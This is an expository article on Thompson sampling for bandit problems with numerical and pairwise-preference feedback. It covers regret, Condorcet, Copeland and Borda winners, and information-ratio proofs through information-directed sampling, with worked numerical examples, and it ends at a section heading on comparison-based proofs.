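# Thompson sampling when feedback is a preference between two options

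## Thompson sampling and learning from comparisons: the basic ideas

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality. The learner holds a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, draws one from that distribution, and takes the option that would be best if the draw were true. William R. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments. Academic researchers largely ignored it for decades. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that have since used it.

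In uses such as advertising, the learner receives a number after each choice, such as one for a click and zero for no click. Often no such number exists. Someone who cannot reliably score a film out of ten can still say which of two films she prefers. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* list diets, video recommendation, tuning walking exoskeletons and choosing between a language model's candidate responses as cases where people compare rather than score. Researchers proved the strongest Bayesian guarantees for Thompson sampling on numerical rewards, by weighing the reward each choice gives up against the information it provides. Comparisons change both quantities, so it is not obvious how much of the theory still applies.

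### Bandits and regret

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a slot machine with K levers, called arms. Each arm a pays out at random around a fixed mean μ(a) that she does not know. In each of T rounds, she pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. She can pull the arm with the best record to earn money now (exploitation) or try another to learn whether it may pay more (exploration).

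Regret measures how much expected reward the learner loses by not knowing which arm is best. If a* is the arm with the highest mean, each pull of arm a adds μ(a*) − μ(a) to the regret. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner who pulls the worse arm 200 times in 1,000 rounds ends with a regret of 20. If she never finds out which arm is better, her regret grows in proportion to T. Theorists therefore look for sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per round falls to zero as T grows.

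A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, its probability distribution over the unknown means before seeing any data. After each observation, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update this distribution to a posterior. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis about the means by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

Since regret depends on the true means, a guarantee has to specify which means it covers. A worst-case bound holds for every problem in some class, for instance every bandit with K arms and means between 0 and 1. Bayesian regret is an average over problems drawn from the prior. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that a worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret, since an average cannot exceed a bound that holds for every problem. The converse is false. If a learner has a regret of 1,000 on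 a problem with a prior probability of one in a thousand, that problem adds only 1 to the Bayesian regret. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the performance measure from the algorithm. Thompson sampling needs a prior in order to act, but one can still evaluate it on a single fixed problem, including one that is unlikely under the prior.

### Thompson's rule

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that cannot wait for more. Suppose the evidence so far gives probability P that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2, and Q = 1 − P that it is worse. Thompson wanted the share of patients given treatment 1, f(P), to rise steadily with P, rather than treating the two alike until the evidence reaches some threshold and then dropping the one that seems worse.

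In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) explained that he chose f to balance two risks. The next patient wrongly gets treatment 1 with probability Q·f(P), and wrongly gets treatment 2 with probability P·(1 − f(P)). These risks are equal only when f(P) = P, which means each treatment gets patients in proportion to the probability that it is the better one. The total risk of a wrong assignment is then 2PQ. If every patient instead got the treatment more likely to be better, the next patient's risk would be only the smaller of P and Q. Thompson's rule accepts the extra risk in order to keep learning, but his argument was about balancing the two errors and did not show that this is the right amount of extra risk. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* makes the related point that neither Thompson sampling nor its main rival, the upper-confidence-bound family, comes from a standard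 optimisation principle such as dynamic programming.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) tries to supply the missing account by using dynamic programming to work backwards from the rule to the objective it optimises.

Statisticians call Thompson's rule probability matching. The learner never has to compute the probabilities that she matches. Write θ for all the unknown means together and H for the history of choices and outcomes. Draw a value θ̂ from the posterior and play the arm that is best under θ̂. Then

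P(play a | H) = P(a is best under θ̂ | H) = P(a is best under θ | H).

The left-hand equality only restates the procedure. The right-hand one holds because, given the history, θ̂ and the true θ have the same distribution, so a is equally likely to be the best arm under either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the same quantity as an integral of the posterior over every θ under which a is the best arm. Thompson sampling replaces that integral with one draw and one maximisation, so it remains practical when there are many arms.

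Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of simulating an outcome for each arm instead of drawing a plausible success rate. A learner that did this would keep choosing at random even if it knew the success rates perfectly, because an arm that succeeds 60% of the time still fails in two out of five simulated trials.

### One round in numbers

Suppose a learner is choosing between two arms, each of which either succeeds or fails on a given trial. Arm A has had two successes and three failures, and arm B has had one trial, which failed. The usual prior for a success rate is a Beta distribution, whose density at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. Starting from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), the learner's posterior is now Beta(3,4) for arm A and Beta(1,2) for arm B, with means of 3/7 (0.43)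 and 1/3 (0.33).

How likely is it that A is really the better arm? Under Beta(1,2), the probability that B's rate lies below x is 1 − (1−x)². Averaging this over A's posterior gives

P(A better) = 1 − (4·5)/(7·8) = 9/14, or about 0.64.

Thompson sampling therefore plays A with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.36. The learner draws one number from each posterior and plays the arm with the higher draw. If the draws are 0.35 for A and 0.52 for B, the learner plays B. If B succeeds, its posterior becomes Beta(2,2) and its probability of being the better arm rises to 25/42, about 0.60. If B fails, that probability drops to 5/21, about 0.24.

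Thompson obtained the value 9/14 for these same counts. To avoid the arithmetic, he built a machine from a cardboard box and ball bearings, some dulled with copper sulphate. For this round it would hold six white balls and two dark ones, lined up at random. Arm A would get the next trial if the fourth white ball came before the second dark one, which has probability 9/14. He tested the machine in four runs of 40 trials, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. It assigned 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials to the treatment that always failed. These experiments were tiny and the problems easy, but each run started with no information about the treatments.

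A greedy rule would play A, because A's mean of 0.43 exceeds B's 0.33, and would return to B only if a run of failures lowered A's mean to B's. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds to each arm's observed average a bonus that shrinks as trials accumulate. The version in the Stanford slides adds √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. In round seven, A scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and B scores 0 + 1.97 = 1.97, so UCB plays B with certainty. Thompson sampling falls between these two rules and randomises its choice. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a family of rules, due to Thall and Wathen, that raises the posterior probabilities to a power. Power zero gives equal randomisation, and the rule approaches the greedy one as the power increases. At power one-half, the probability of playing A in this example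 would be 0.57.

Adding a third arm shows the advantage of Thompson sampling over random exploration. Russo and colleagues consider two arms with 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 trials each, and a third with two successes in five. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A rule that explores by picking arms at random would use as many exploratory trials on the second arm, which is almost certainly inferior, as on the third, about which little is known. Russo and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule sometimes kept playing a poor arm indefinitely, because two early successes on the worst arm can raise its estimate above 0.5, the starting estimate for the untried arms. Thompson sampling was playing the best arm by round 1,000 in the overwhelming majority of runs.

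### From rewards to duels

In the dueling-bandit problem, the learner picks two arms, a and b, and finds out only which of them won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) traces the problem to Yue and Joachims (2009) and Yue et al. (2012). The most the learner can discover from duels is the preference matrix, the table of probabilities q(a,b) that a wins against b. By definition, q(a,b) + q(b,a) = 1 and q(a,a) = 1/2. Arm a beats arm b if q(a,b) exceeds 1/2. The survey leaves ties aside, since awarding half a point to each arm has the same expected effect as tossing a coin for the winner.

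With ten arms the matrix contains 45 unknown numbers, and nothing so far stops them from being incoherent. Yue and Joachims imposed order through utilities. Each arm has a hidden value u(a), and an increasing link function σ turns differences of value into probabilities:

q(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), with σ(0) = 1/2 and σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

If σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If three arms have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the top arm beats the middle one with probability σ(1) = 0.73, the middle beats the bottom with the same probability, and the top beats the bottom with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Adding 100 to all three utilities would change none of these probabilities, so ten arms now require only nine numbers. In 2014, Ailon and co-authors instead used a linear link, q(a,b) = (1 + u(a) − u(b))/2, with utilities between 0 and 1.

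The 2012 paper by Yue and co-authors puts conditions on the matrix itself instead of using utilities. It assumes that the arms have a total order and that, for any a above b above c, the margin by which a beats c (its win probability minus 1/2) is at least as large as a's margin over b and b's margin over c, and no larger than their sum. In the Bradley–Terry example, these margins are 0.38, 0.23 and 0.23, which satisfy both requirements.

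When each arm has a utility, the natural thing for Thompson sampling to draw is a vector of utilities, one for each arm. This is harder than in the Beta example because a Gaussian prior on utilities combined with logistic outcomes gives a posterior that is not Gaussian and has no convenient formula. The Stanford slides use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. Theorems about exact posterior draws do not automatically apply to an algorithm that makes approximate ones.

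### Which arm is the best one?

With numerical rewards the best arm is the one with the highest mean. With a general preference matrix there are several candidates for the title:

- A Condorcet winner beats every other arm.
- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other arms.
- A Borda winner has the highest average probability of winning against the others.

Here is a made-up matrix for four arms. Each entry is the probability that the row's arm beats the column's arm.

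| | W | X | Y | Z | Arms beaten | Average against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 |

No arm beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. W is the Copeland winner because it beats two arms. X is the Borda winner because it beats Z by a wide margin. If W's chance of beating Z rises from 0.40 to 0.51, W becomes the Condorcet winner, but its average chance of winning is only 0.54, so X is still the Borda winner. A Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner too, so the Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners can never be three different arms.

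This trouble does not arise under a utility model, because the arm with the highest utility beats every other arm and also has the best average, whatever the link function. But real preferences need not fit a utility model. The Stanford slides describe three groups of voters who rank pizza toppings. The first group prefers pepperoni to mushroom to Hawaiian, the second mushroom to Hawaiian to pepperoni, and the third Hawaiian to pepperoni to mushroom. If the groups are equal in size, each topping beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. For such cases the slides also define a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over arms. In this example, picking a topping uniformly at random does no worse than even against any fixed choice.

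Once we choose a definition of "best", a posterior draw can always produce a best arm. Two algorithms both called Thompson sampling may therefore look for different arms because they use different definitions.

### What a duel costs and what it teaches

Suppose a best arm a* exists and beats the rest. The definition of regret that Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe as common charges a duel between a and b with the average of the two shortfalls in win probability:

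½·[q(a*,a) − ½] + ½·[q(a*,b) − ½].

Strong regret is the larger of the two shortfalls and weak regret is the smaller, so weak regret is zero whenever either arm is the best. Some papers add the two shortfalls instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret. If the arms have utilities, one can measure the shortfall in utility instead, as u(a*) − ½·[u(a) + u(b)].

In the Bradley–Terry example, a duel between the middle and bottom arms has a regret of 0.31 in win probability (strong 0.38, weak 0.23) and 1.5 in utility. The two measures diverge when arms are far apart in utility. Arms ten and twenty units of utility below the best both lose to it almost always. Each therefore has a win-probability shortfall of nearly 0.5, the maximum, but the second arm's utility shortfall is twice the first's. A regret bound in one unit therefore doesn't imply a bound of the same size in the other.

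Without a Condorcet winner, the regret formula can give negative values. If the reference is W, the Copeland winner in the table, and Z duels itself, the regret is −0.10 because Z beats W. This amounts to a reward for playing an arm that is not the target. Researchers studying Copeland or Borda winners therefore have to measure regret as a shortfall in the corresponding score.

Regret depends on the utilities of both arms, but the outcome of a duel depends only on how the two compare. Suppose four arms have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0. The stronger arm wins 73 times in 100 whether the duel is between the top two or the bottom two, although the average utility shortfall is 0.5 for the top pair and 9.5 for the bottom pair. A learner who duels two bad arms sees only which one won, not the low payout a gambler would see after pulling a bad lever. She has to infer how poor both arms are from other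 duels that link them to better ones.

A learner can recover something like a reward by matching arm a against a randomly chosen opponent and scoring a win as 1. The expected score is then the arm's Borda average, and any ordinary bandit algorithm can run on these scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this the Borda reduction. It works for finding the Borda winner, but the random opponents also count towards regret, and they keep adding to it long after the learner has identified the winner.

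The other peculiarity is that a learner gains no information when an arm duels itself. Each copy wins with probability 1/2 under every hypothesis about the matrix, so Bayes' rule multiplies all the weights by the same number and the posterior doesn't change. A duel between different arms can change it. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a is one unit of utility better than b and that b is one unit better than a. One win for a over b raises the weight on the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. Yet when a Condorcet winner exists, the only duel with zero average regret is that winner against itself. A good learner must therefore eventually settle on a duel that gives it no information, but not too early.

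The early algorithms handled this in two stages. They compared arms until one was identified as best with high confidence, then played that arm against itself for the remaining rounds. If the chance of committing to the wrong arm is at most 1/T, the mistake adds at most a constant to the expected regret, because it lasts at most T rounds. However, the learner must know T in advance.

Thompson sampling has no separate stages, and applied literally to duels, it fails in the first round. Each posterior draw has one best arm. If that arm takes both places in the duel, the result gives no information, so the posterior never changes. The information ratio, used in the main proofs for numerical rewards, divides a round's squared expected regret by the information the round yields, and here it would divide a positive number by zero. The second arm therefore has to be chosen differently. Double posterior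 sampling chooses it using a fresh, independent draw, and Wu and Liu's 2016 D-TS algorithm adds confidence bounds that rule out some arms.

If two arms have posterior probabilities P and Q of being best, two independent draws pick different arms with probability 2PQ, which is also Thompson's expression for the total risk of a wrong assignment. When P and Q are 9/14 and 5/14, the draws differ in 46% of rounds. Once P reaches 0.99, they differ in about 2% of rounds, and only those duels can still change the posterior.

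## Information-theoretic proofs for numerical rewards

Thompson sampling explores because its posterior draws vary. The learner never calculates what a pull would teach her, so it is not obvious that she learns fast enough. Russo and Van Roy (2014) proved in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* that she does, for any prior over problems with finitely many arms and bounded rewards. They argue that a learner who is losing reward must also be learning which arm is best, and that there is only a limited amount to learn.

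### Entropy and information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ P(x)·log P(x).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when X is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K possible values are equally likely. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and ten equally likely arms have 2.30.

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

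D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative, and is zero only when P and Q are the same. If the data come from P, it is the average amount by which one observation raises the log odds of P over Q.

The mutual information between X and Y is the expected fall in the entropy of X when someone observes Y. It is also the average distance between the distribution of Y for a particular x and the distribution of Y overall:

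I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ P(x)·D(P(Y|X=x) ‖ P(Y)).

Russo and Van Roy use the difference of entropies to limit the total information the learner can gain, and the sum of relative entropies to show that a round with high expected regret must also be informative. They also need the chain rule, which states that the information in a sequence of observations is the sum of what each observation adds to those before it.

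### From the information ratio to a bound on regret

Let A* be the best arm, which the learner doesn't know. In round t she plays arm A_t and sees the outcome Y_t. Given the history up to that point, write r_t for the regret she should expect in this round, and g_t for the mutual information between A* and the pair (A_t, Y_t). The information ratio is

Γ_t = r_t² / g_t.

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some constant Γ, whatever the history. Then r_t is at most √(Γ·g_t). Adding up the rounds and averaging over histories gives

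E[regret] ≤ √Γ · Σ E[√g_t] ≤ √(Γ·T·Σ E[g_t]).

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: a sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under them. By the chain rule, Σ E[g_t] is the information that the whole history holds about A*. That equals H(A*) minus whatever entropy is left at the end, and since entropy is never negative, the total cannot exceed H(A*). Therefore

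E[regret] ≤ √(Γ·H(A*)·T).

With ten equally likely arms, a learner has only 2.30 nats to acquire, however long she plays.

These proofs square the regret because regret per nat of information has no upper limit. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 + x and the other with probability 0.5 − x, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In the first round, the learner's expected regret is x, and for small x it gains about 2x² nats of information about which arm is better. Halving x halves the regret but quarters the information, while squared regret per nat stays close to 1/2.

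This bound holds for any rule whose information ratio stays below Γ. The remaining step is to find a value of Γ for Thompson sampling.

### Why the ratio is at most K/2

Take a single round and drop the subscript t. Let p(a) be the posterior probability that arm a is the best. By probability matching, p(a) is also the probability that the learner plays a, and given the history, her random draw is independent of the truth. Write

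s(a,b) = E[R_a | A* = b] − E[R_a]

for the change in the expected reward of arm a if the learner were to discover that b is the best arm. The best arm earns Σ p(a)·E[R_a | A* = a] on average, and Thompson sampling earns Σ p(a)·E[R_a]. The expected regret is the difference,

r = Σ_a p(a)·s(a,a).

The choice of arm carries no information about A* by itself, so only the outcome counts:

g = Σ_a Σ_b p(a)·p(b)·D(P(Y_a | A* = b) ‖ P(Y_a)).

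Pinsker's inequality connects the two formulas. If rewards lie in an interval of length one, two distributions whose mean rewards differ by s have a relative entropy of at least 2s². Hence g is at least 2·Σ_a Σ_b p(a)·p(b)·s(a,b)². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the K terms of r then gives

r² ≤ K·Σ_a p(a)²·s(a,a)² ≤ K·Σ_a Σ_b p(a)·p(b)·s(a,b)² ≤ (K/2)·g.

The middle inequality holds because the terms with a ≠ b are never negative. They measure how much the expected reward of one arm depends on whether another arm is the best. When arms are closely related, these terms are large, and the true ratio can be far below K/2.

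Probability matching matters here because the same p(a) is both the chance that arm a is best and the chance of playing it. A greedy learner doesn't match probabilities, and its information ratio can be infinite. If one arm's mean reward is known to be 0.5 and the other's is probably lower, a greedy learner plays the known arm forever. Its expected regret is positive because the other arm might be better, but it gains no information, so the ratio divides by zero.

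For Thompson sampling with K arms, the result is

E[regret] ≤ √(K·H(A*)·T/2) ≤ √(K·T·ln K/2).

With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 339, or 0.034 per round. If the prior gives one arm a 90% chance of being best and divides the rest equally among the others, the entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.54 nats and the bound falls to 165. Russo and Van Roy knew of no earlier regret bound, for any algorithm, that depended on how uncertain the learner is about which arm is best.

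They compare their bound with one by Bubeck and Liu, who showed in 2013 that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(KT) and that under some priors no algorithm can achieve regret below √(KT)/20. Bubeck and Liu's upper bound is better for large K because it lacks the factor √(ln K), but for ten arms and 10,000 rounds it is about 4,430, thirteen times the information-theoretic bound.

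### Two arms in numbers

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the learner has no idea which is which. The entropy of A* is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the first round Thompson sampling picks an arm at random and expects to earn 0.5, where the best arm would earn 0.7, so the regret is 0.2. The chosen arm pays with probability 0.5 overall, but with probability 0.7 if it is the good arm and 0.3 if it is the bad one. Both cases lie equally far from 0.5, and the information is

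g = 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.0823 nats.

The ratio is 0.04/0.0823 = 0.486, below the general bound of K/2 = 1. After the first round, the posterior is 0.7 for one arm and 0.3 for the other, whatever the outcome. In the second round, the expected regret is 0.168, the information is 0.069 nats and the ratio is 0.41.

For 1,000 rounds the general bound is 26.3, but the expected regret in this problem is only 1.67, even over an unlimited number of rounds. That figure can be calculated exactly because a success on one arm is as strong evidence as a failure on the other, so the log-odds follow a simple random walk. The bound is loose because it has to cover every prior on two arms, including priors on much harder problems. If the arms had success probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, the regret over an unlimited run would be about 35. For a given T, regret is largest when the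 gap between the arms is around 1/√T, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough for the regret to add up.

### Linear rewards and full information

The ratio of 0.486 lies just below 1/2 for a reason. Suppose d known features describe each arm, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. Pulling one arm then gives information about all the others. To exploit this, Russo and Van Roy put the numbers √(p(a)·p(b))·s(a,b) into a K-by-K matrix. The diagonal adds up to r, and g is at least twice the sum of all the squared entries. For any square matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. Here each s(a,b) is the product of arm a's feature vector and a vector of d changes in the expected weights, so the rank cannot exceed d. It follows that Γ ≤ d/2 and

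E[regret] ≤ √(d·H(A*)·T/2).

For a thousand films with five features each, the information ratio is at most 2.5, compared with 500 under the general bound. In the two-arm example, subtracting 0.5 from the rewards leaves +0.2 for one arm and −0.2 for the other. A single unknown sign determines both values, so d is 1 and the ratio is at most 1/2.

The other favourable case is full information, in which the learner sees the reward every arm would have given. An investor who buys one share, for example, can still read the prices of all the rest. Each round provides the same information whichever arm the learner picks, so the factor K disappears from the proof and the ratio is at most 1/2 for any number of arms. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is now 107. For both cases Russo and Van Roy cite lower bounds of the same order, so under some priors no algorithm could improve on these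 bounds by more than a constant factor.

### Very many arms

If K arms are equally likely to be best, the entropy of A* is ln K, which grows without limit as K does. For a continuum of arms, the bound can be infinite. But when many arms are similar, a learner doesn't need to find the best one, because others give almost as much reward. Dong and Van Roy (2018) based a proof on this idea in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*. The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how much information a description needs if some error is acceptable.

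They divide the possible values of the unknown θ into cells. Within a cell, acting on one value when another is true costs at most ε per round. If ψ is the cell that contains the truth, then

E[regret] ≤ √(Γ·I(θ;ψ)·T) + ε·T,

and I(θ;ψ) is at most the logarithm of the number of cells. The learner still runs ordinary Thompson sampling. Only the proof changes: it compares each round with an imaginary version of the algorithm that tries to learn ψ alone. That version's regret is within ε of the real one, and it gains no more information about ψ. The Γ in the formula is the information ratio of this imaginary version.

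For linear rewards with features and weights in the unit ball, (1/ε + 1)^d cells are enough, and the ratio is still at most d/2. Setting ε = d/√(2T) gives

E[regret] ≤ d·√(T·log(3 + 3√(2T)/d)).

The new bound does not depend on the number of arms, and it exceeds the known lower bound, of order d√T, by a factor of order √(log T). The refinement is useful mainly for infinite sets of arms. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is 1,058, and the older one, √(d·T·ln K/2), is lower unless there are more than 10^19 arms. Dong and Van Roy also extended the refinement to logistic rewards, but their proof assumes a conjecture about the ratio.

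### When the best arm changes from round to round

In a contextual problem, the learner sees some information before each choice, and the best action depends on it. For example, a news site knows something about each visitor before it picks a story, and the best story varies by visitor. The original ratio can be misleading in such problems. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always earns a low reward, but its outcome reveals the best action for the current visitor and nothing about anyone else. A learner who always takes that action has a low ratio because she gains a lot of information about the current best action, yet her regret grows in proportion to T. Each visitor brings a new A*, so the entropy of a single A* no longer limits the total information she can gain.

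They instead count information about θ, which determines the losses in every context and never changes. The lifted information ratio is the squared regret of a round divided by the information gained about θ. If this ratio is at most ρ, the regret over T rounds is at most √(ρ·H(θ)·T). The bound uses H(θ) as a limit on the total information gained, which follows from how the learner assigns probabilities. Before any data arrive, the learner's probability for a sequence of outcomes is an average over all values of θ, weighted by the prior Q. This average includes the true value, so it is at least Q(θ) times the probability under the true θ. The log-probability of the whole sequence under the true θ therefore exceeds the learner's by at most −log Q(θ), which averages to H(θ) over the prior.

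With K actions and binary losses, Neu and colleagues show that ρ is at most 2K, four times the constant in the original theorem. For linear losses the bound is d/2, as before. If the prior covers N candidate values of θ, the regret is at most √(2KT·log N), which is the best possible order for unstructured contextual problems. This bound holds even if an adversary picks the contexts, as long as the adversary sees only the history and not θ.

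The older approach treated each complete policy, a choice of action for every context, as an arm. With 1,000 kinds of visitor and ten stories, the entropy of the best policy can be as high as 2,303 nats, whereas a prior over a million candidate models has an entropy of at most 13.8 nats. But a bound based on information about θ is loose when many values of θ share the same best actions, because it includes uncertainty that doesn't affect what the learner should do. Neu and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend from Bayesian to worst-case regret. They cite a counterexample by Zhang (2021) that suggests this is impossible in general without modifying Thompson sampling.

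### The logarithmic factor

For K independent arms the best possible order of regret is √(KT), so the factor √(ln K) in Russo and Van Roy's bound is unnecessary. Using the Tsallis entropy instead of Shannon entropy removes this factor. The Tsallis entropy measures uncertainty by 2·Σ√p(a), up to a constant. *A Bit Better?* (Devraj, Van Roy and Xu, 2021) summarises the earlier work that made this substitution. The ratio for Thompson sampling becomes at most √K and the total information at most 2√K, so the regret is at most √(2KT). This is smaller than Russo and Van Roy's bound of √(K·T·ln K/2) when there are 55 or more arms.

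Devraj and colleagues then asked whether ordinary entropy could do as well. They studied problems in which one arm gives a reward with probability p + ε, all the others give one with probability p, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. When ε is small enough, every algorithm has an ordinary information ratio of at least K/20 at some point. A proof that relies only on the largest value of the ratio therefore cannot remove the logarithm.

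The ratio doesn't stay that high, however. For Thompson sampling in these problems, it is at most 8 in round t with probability at least 1 − √(8K/t)/ε. In the remaining cases the learner loses at most ε, because no arm is worse than that. The ε cancels, and the total is at most

√(8·T·ln K) + Σ √(8K/t) ≤ 6√(2KT).

At least in this family of problems, a proof using ordinary entropy gives the right order if it accounts for how the ratio changes over time.

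### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an action affects later rewards because it moves the learner to a new state. The learner divides her time into episodes of a fixed number of steps. At the start of each episode, she draws a complete model of rewards and transitions from the posterior, works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends.

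Earlier proofs for this algorithm either restricted the prior, for instance by making different parts of the model independent, or gave bounds well above the known lower bound. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, report a proof for the unmodified algorithm under any joint prior. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term of their bound on Bayesian regret is of order

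√(states × actions × steps³ × episodes).

This is the minimax rate, the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee across all such problems. The bound also has a second term of order states² × actions × steps², which grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. In a problem with ten states, five actions and 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is larger until about 100,000 episodes, so the bound is optimal only for long runs.

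Goo and Hong did not use the information ratio, and they explain why doing so would be hard. The natural way to cover all priors is to multiply the largest ratio under any prior by the largest entropy under any prior, but these two maxima may belong to different priors. Goo and Hong construct a problem with two priors in which the product of the separate maxima is far larger than the product of ratio and entropy under either prior.

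Goo and Hong's proof starts from the fact behind probability matching, which is that the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution given the history. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average, so the expected regret of an episode is the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in the true one. They bound this difference by comparing both models with the transition frequencies the learner has observed. The theorem assumes exact posterior draws and exact planning. The preprint dates from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

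### An action that reveals the answer

These bounds have the best possible order, or nearly so, for the hardest priors. For a particular prior, Thompson sampling can still be much worse than the best algorithm. Because of probability matching, the learner never plays an action that is certainly not the best, however much she would learn from it.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which Thompson sampling explores inefficiently. There are K ordinary actions. One of them, action θ, gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An extra action, numbered 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), so trying it once identifies θ. Thompson sampling never selects action 0, because its reward is at most 1/2 and it is therefore never the best action. Instead, it tries the ordinary actions one by one. With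 K = 1,000, it makes 499.5 wrong choices on average, whereas a learner that started with action 0 would have a total regret of less than 1.

The information ratio measures this inefficiency. In the first round, an ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.999 and provides 0.0079 nats of information, a ratio of about 126. Action 0 has an expected regret of 0.996 and provides all 6.9 nats, a ratio of 0.14. Even the larger ratio is well below the theorem's bound of K/2 = 500. The theorem allows regret to grow with the number of actions, as it does in this problem.

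Russo and Van Roy's next example is less contrived, since it has no action designed to give away the answer. Exactly one of d components has an effect, and an action spreads one unit of effort evenly over any set of components. The reward is the share of effort that lands on the right one. The best action puts all the effort on that component, so Thompson sampling only ever tests one component at a time. Spreading the effort over half of the remaining candidates has the same expected reward and rules out half of them. With 1,024 components, this binary search takes ten rounds, while Thompson sampling may need about a thousand.

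### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy respond by turning the information ratio from a tool of proof into a rule for choosing actions. In each round, information-directed sampling picks the probabilities π over actions that minimise

(expected regret under π)² / (expected information about A* under π).

In the example with action 0, this rule plays action 0 first because that action has the lowest expected regret and gives the most information. In the example with d components, it does the binary search.

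The rule minimises its ratio over options that include Thompson sampling's probabilities, so at any given posterior its ratio is no higher than Thompson sampling's. The bounds of K/2, d/2 and 1/2 therefore apply to it too. Its total regret is not guaranteed to be lower, because the two algorithms see different data and reach different posteriors. The general theorems give both the same guarantee, and the evidence for an advantage comes from examples and simulations. Russo and Van Roy found that the rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling in simulated problems with binary, Gaussian and linear rewards. Devraj and colleagues found the same in their problems with one good arm among 40 to 100, over 160 to 200 runs for each number of arms. Using Tsallis instead of ordinary entropy in the rule made no detectable difference in their simulations.

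The minimising probabilities never need to involve more than two actions, but the rule does need to randomise. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward half the time, and the other gives one either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. If a rule always makes the same choice at the same posterior, and it plays the known arm at some posterior, then with that posterior as the prior it learns nothing. The posterior doesn't change, so the rule never tries the other arm. If the rule instead plays the uncertain arm at every posterior, it keeps doing so even when the evidence against that arm is overwhelming. Either way, regret grows in proportion to T for some prior.

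A drawback of information-directed sampling is that it must compute the expected regret and information gain of every action, which can require integrals over many dimensions that Thompson sampling avoids. Russo and Van Roy offer approximations for some common problems and leave other problems open.

The designer also has to decide what the information should be about. Russo and Van Roy consider a shop that may display any number of products to a customer whose order of preference is unknown. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then takes her favourite. A rule that rewards information about the whole preference order will still withdraw her favourite product to learn which one she likes second best. Rewarding information about A* avoids this, because the best action is known from the start.

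In another of their examples, the shop has room for only m products, each suited to one type of customer, and doesn't know the type of the customer it is serving. If it knew, it would fill every place with products suited to that type, so Thompson sampling always shows m products of a single type. Information-directed sampling shows m different ones and identifies the customer's type about m times faster. Under Thompson sampling, the customer chooses among m equivalent products with the same probabilities whatever her type, so the shop learns only from the numerical review she also leaves.

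## Information-theoretic proofs for pairwise comparisons

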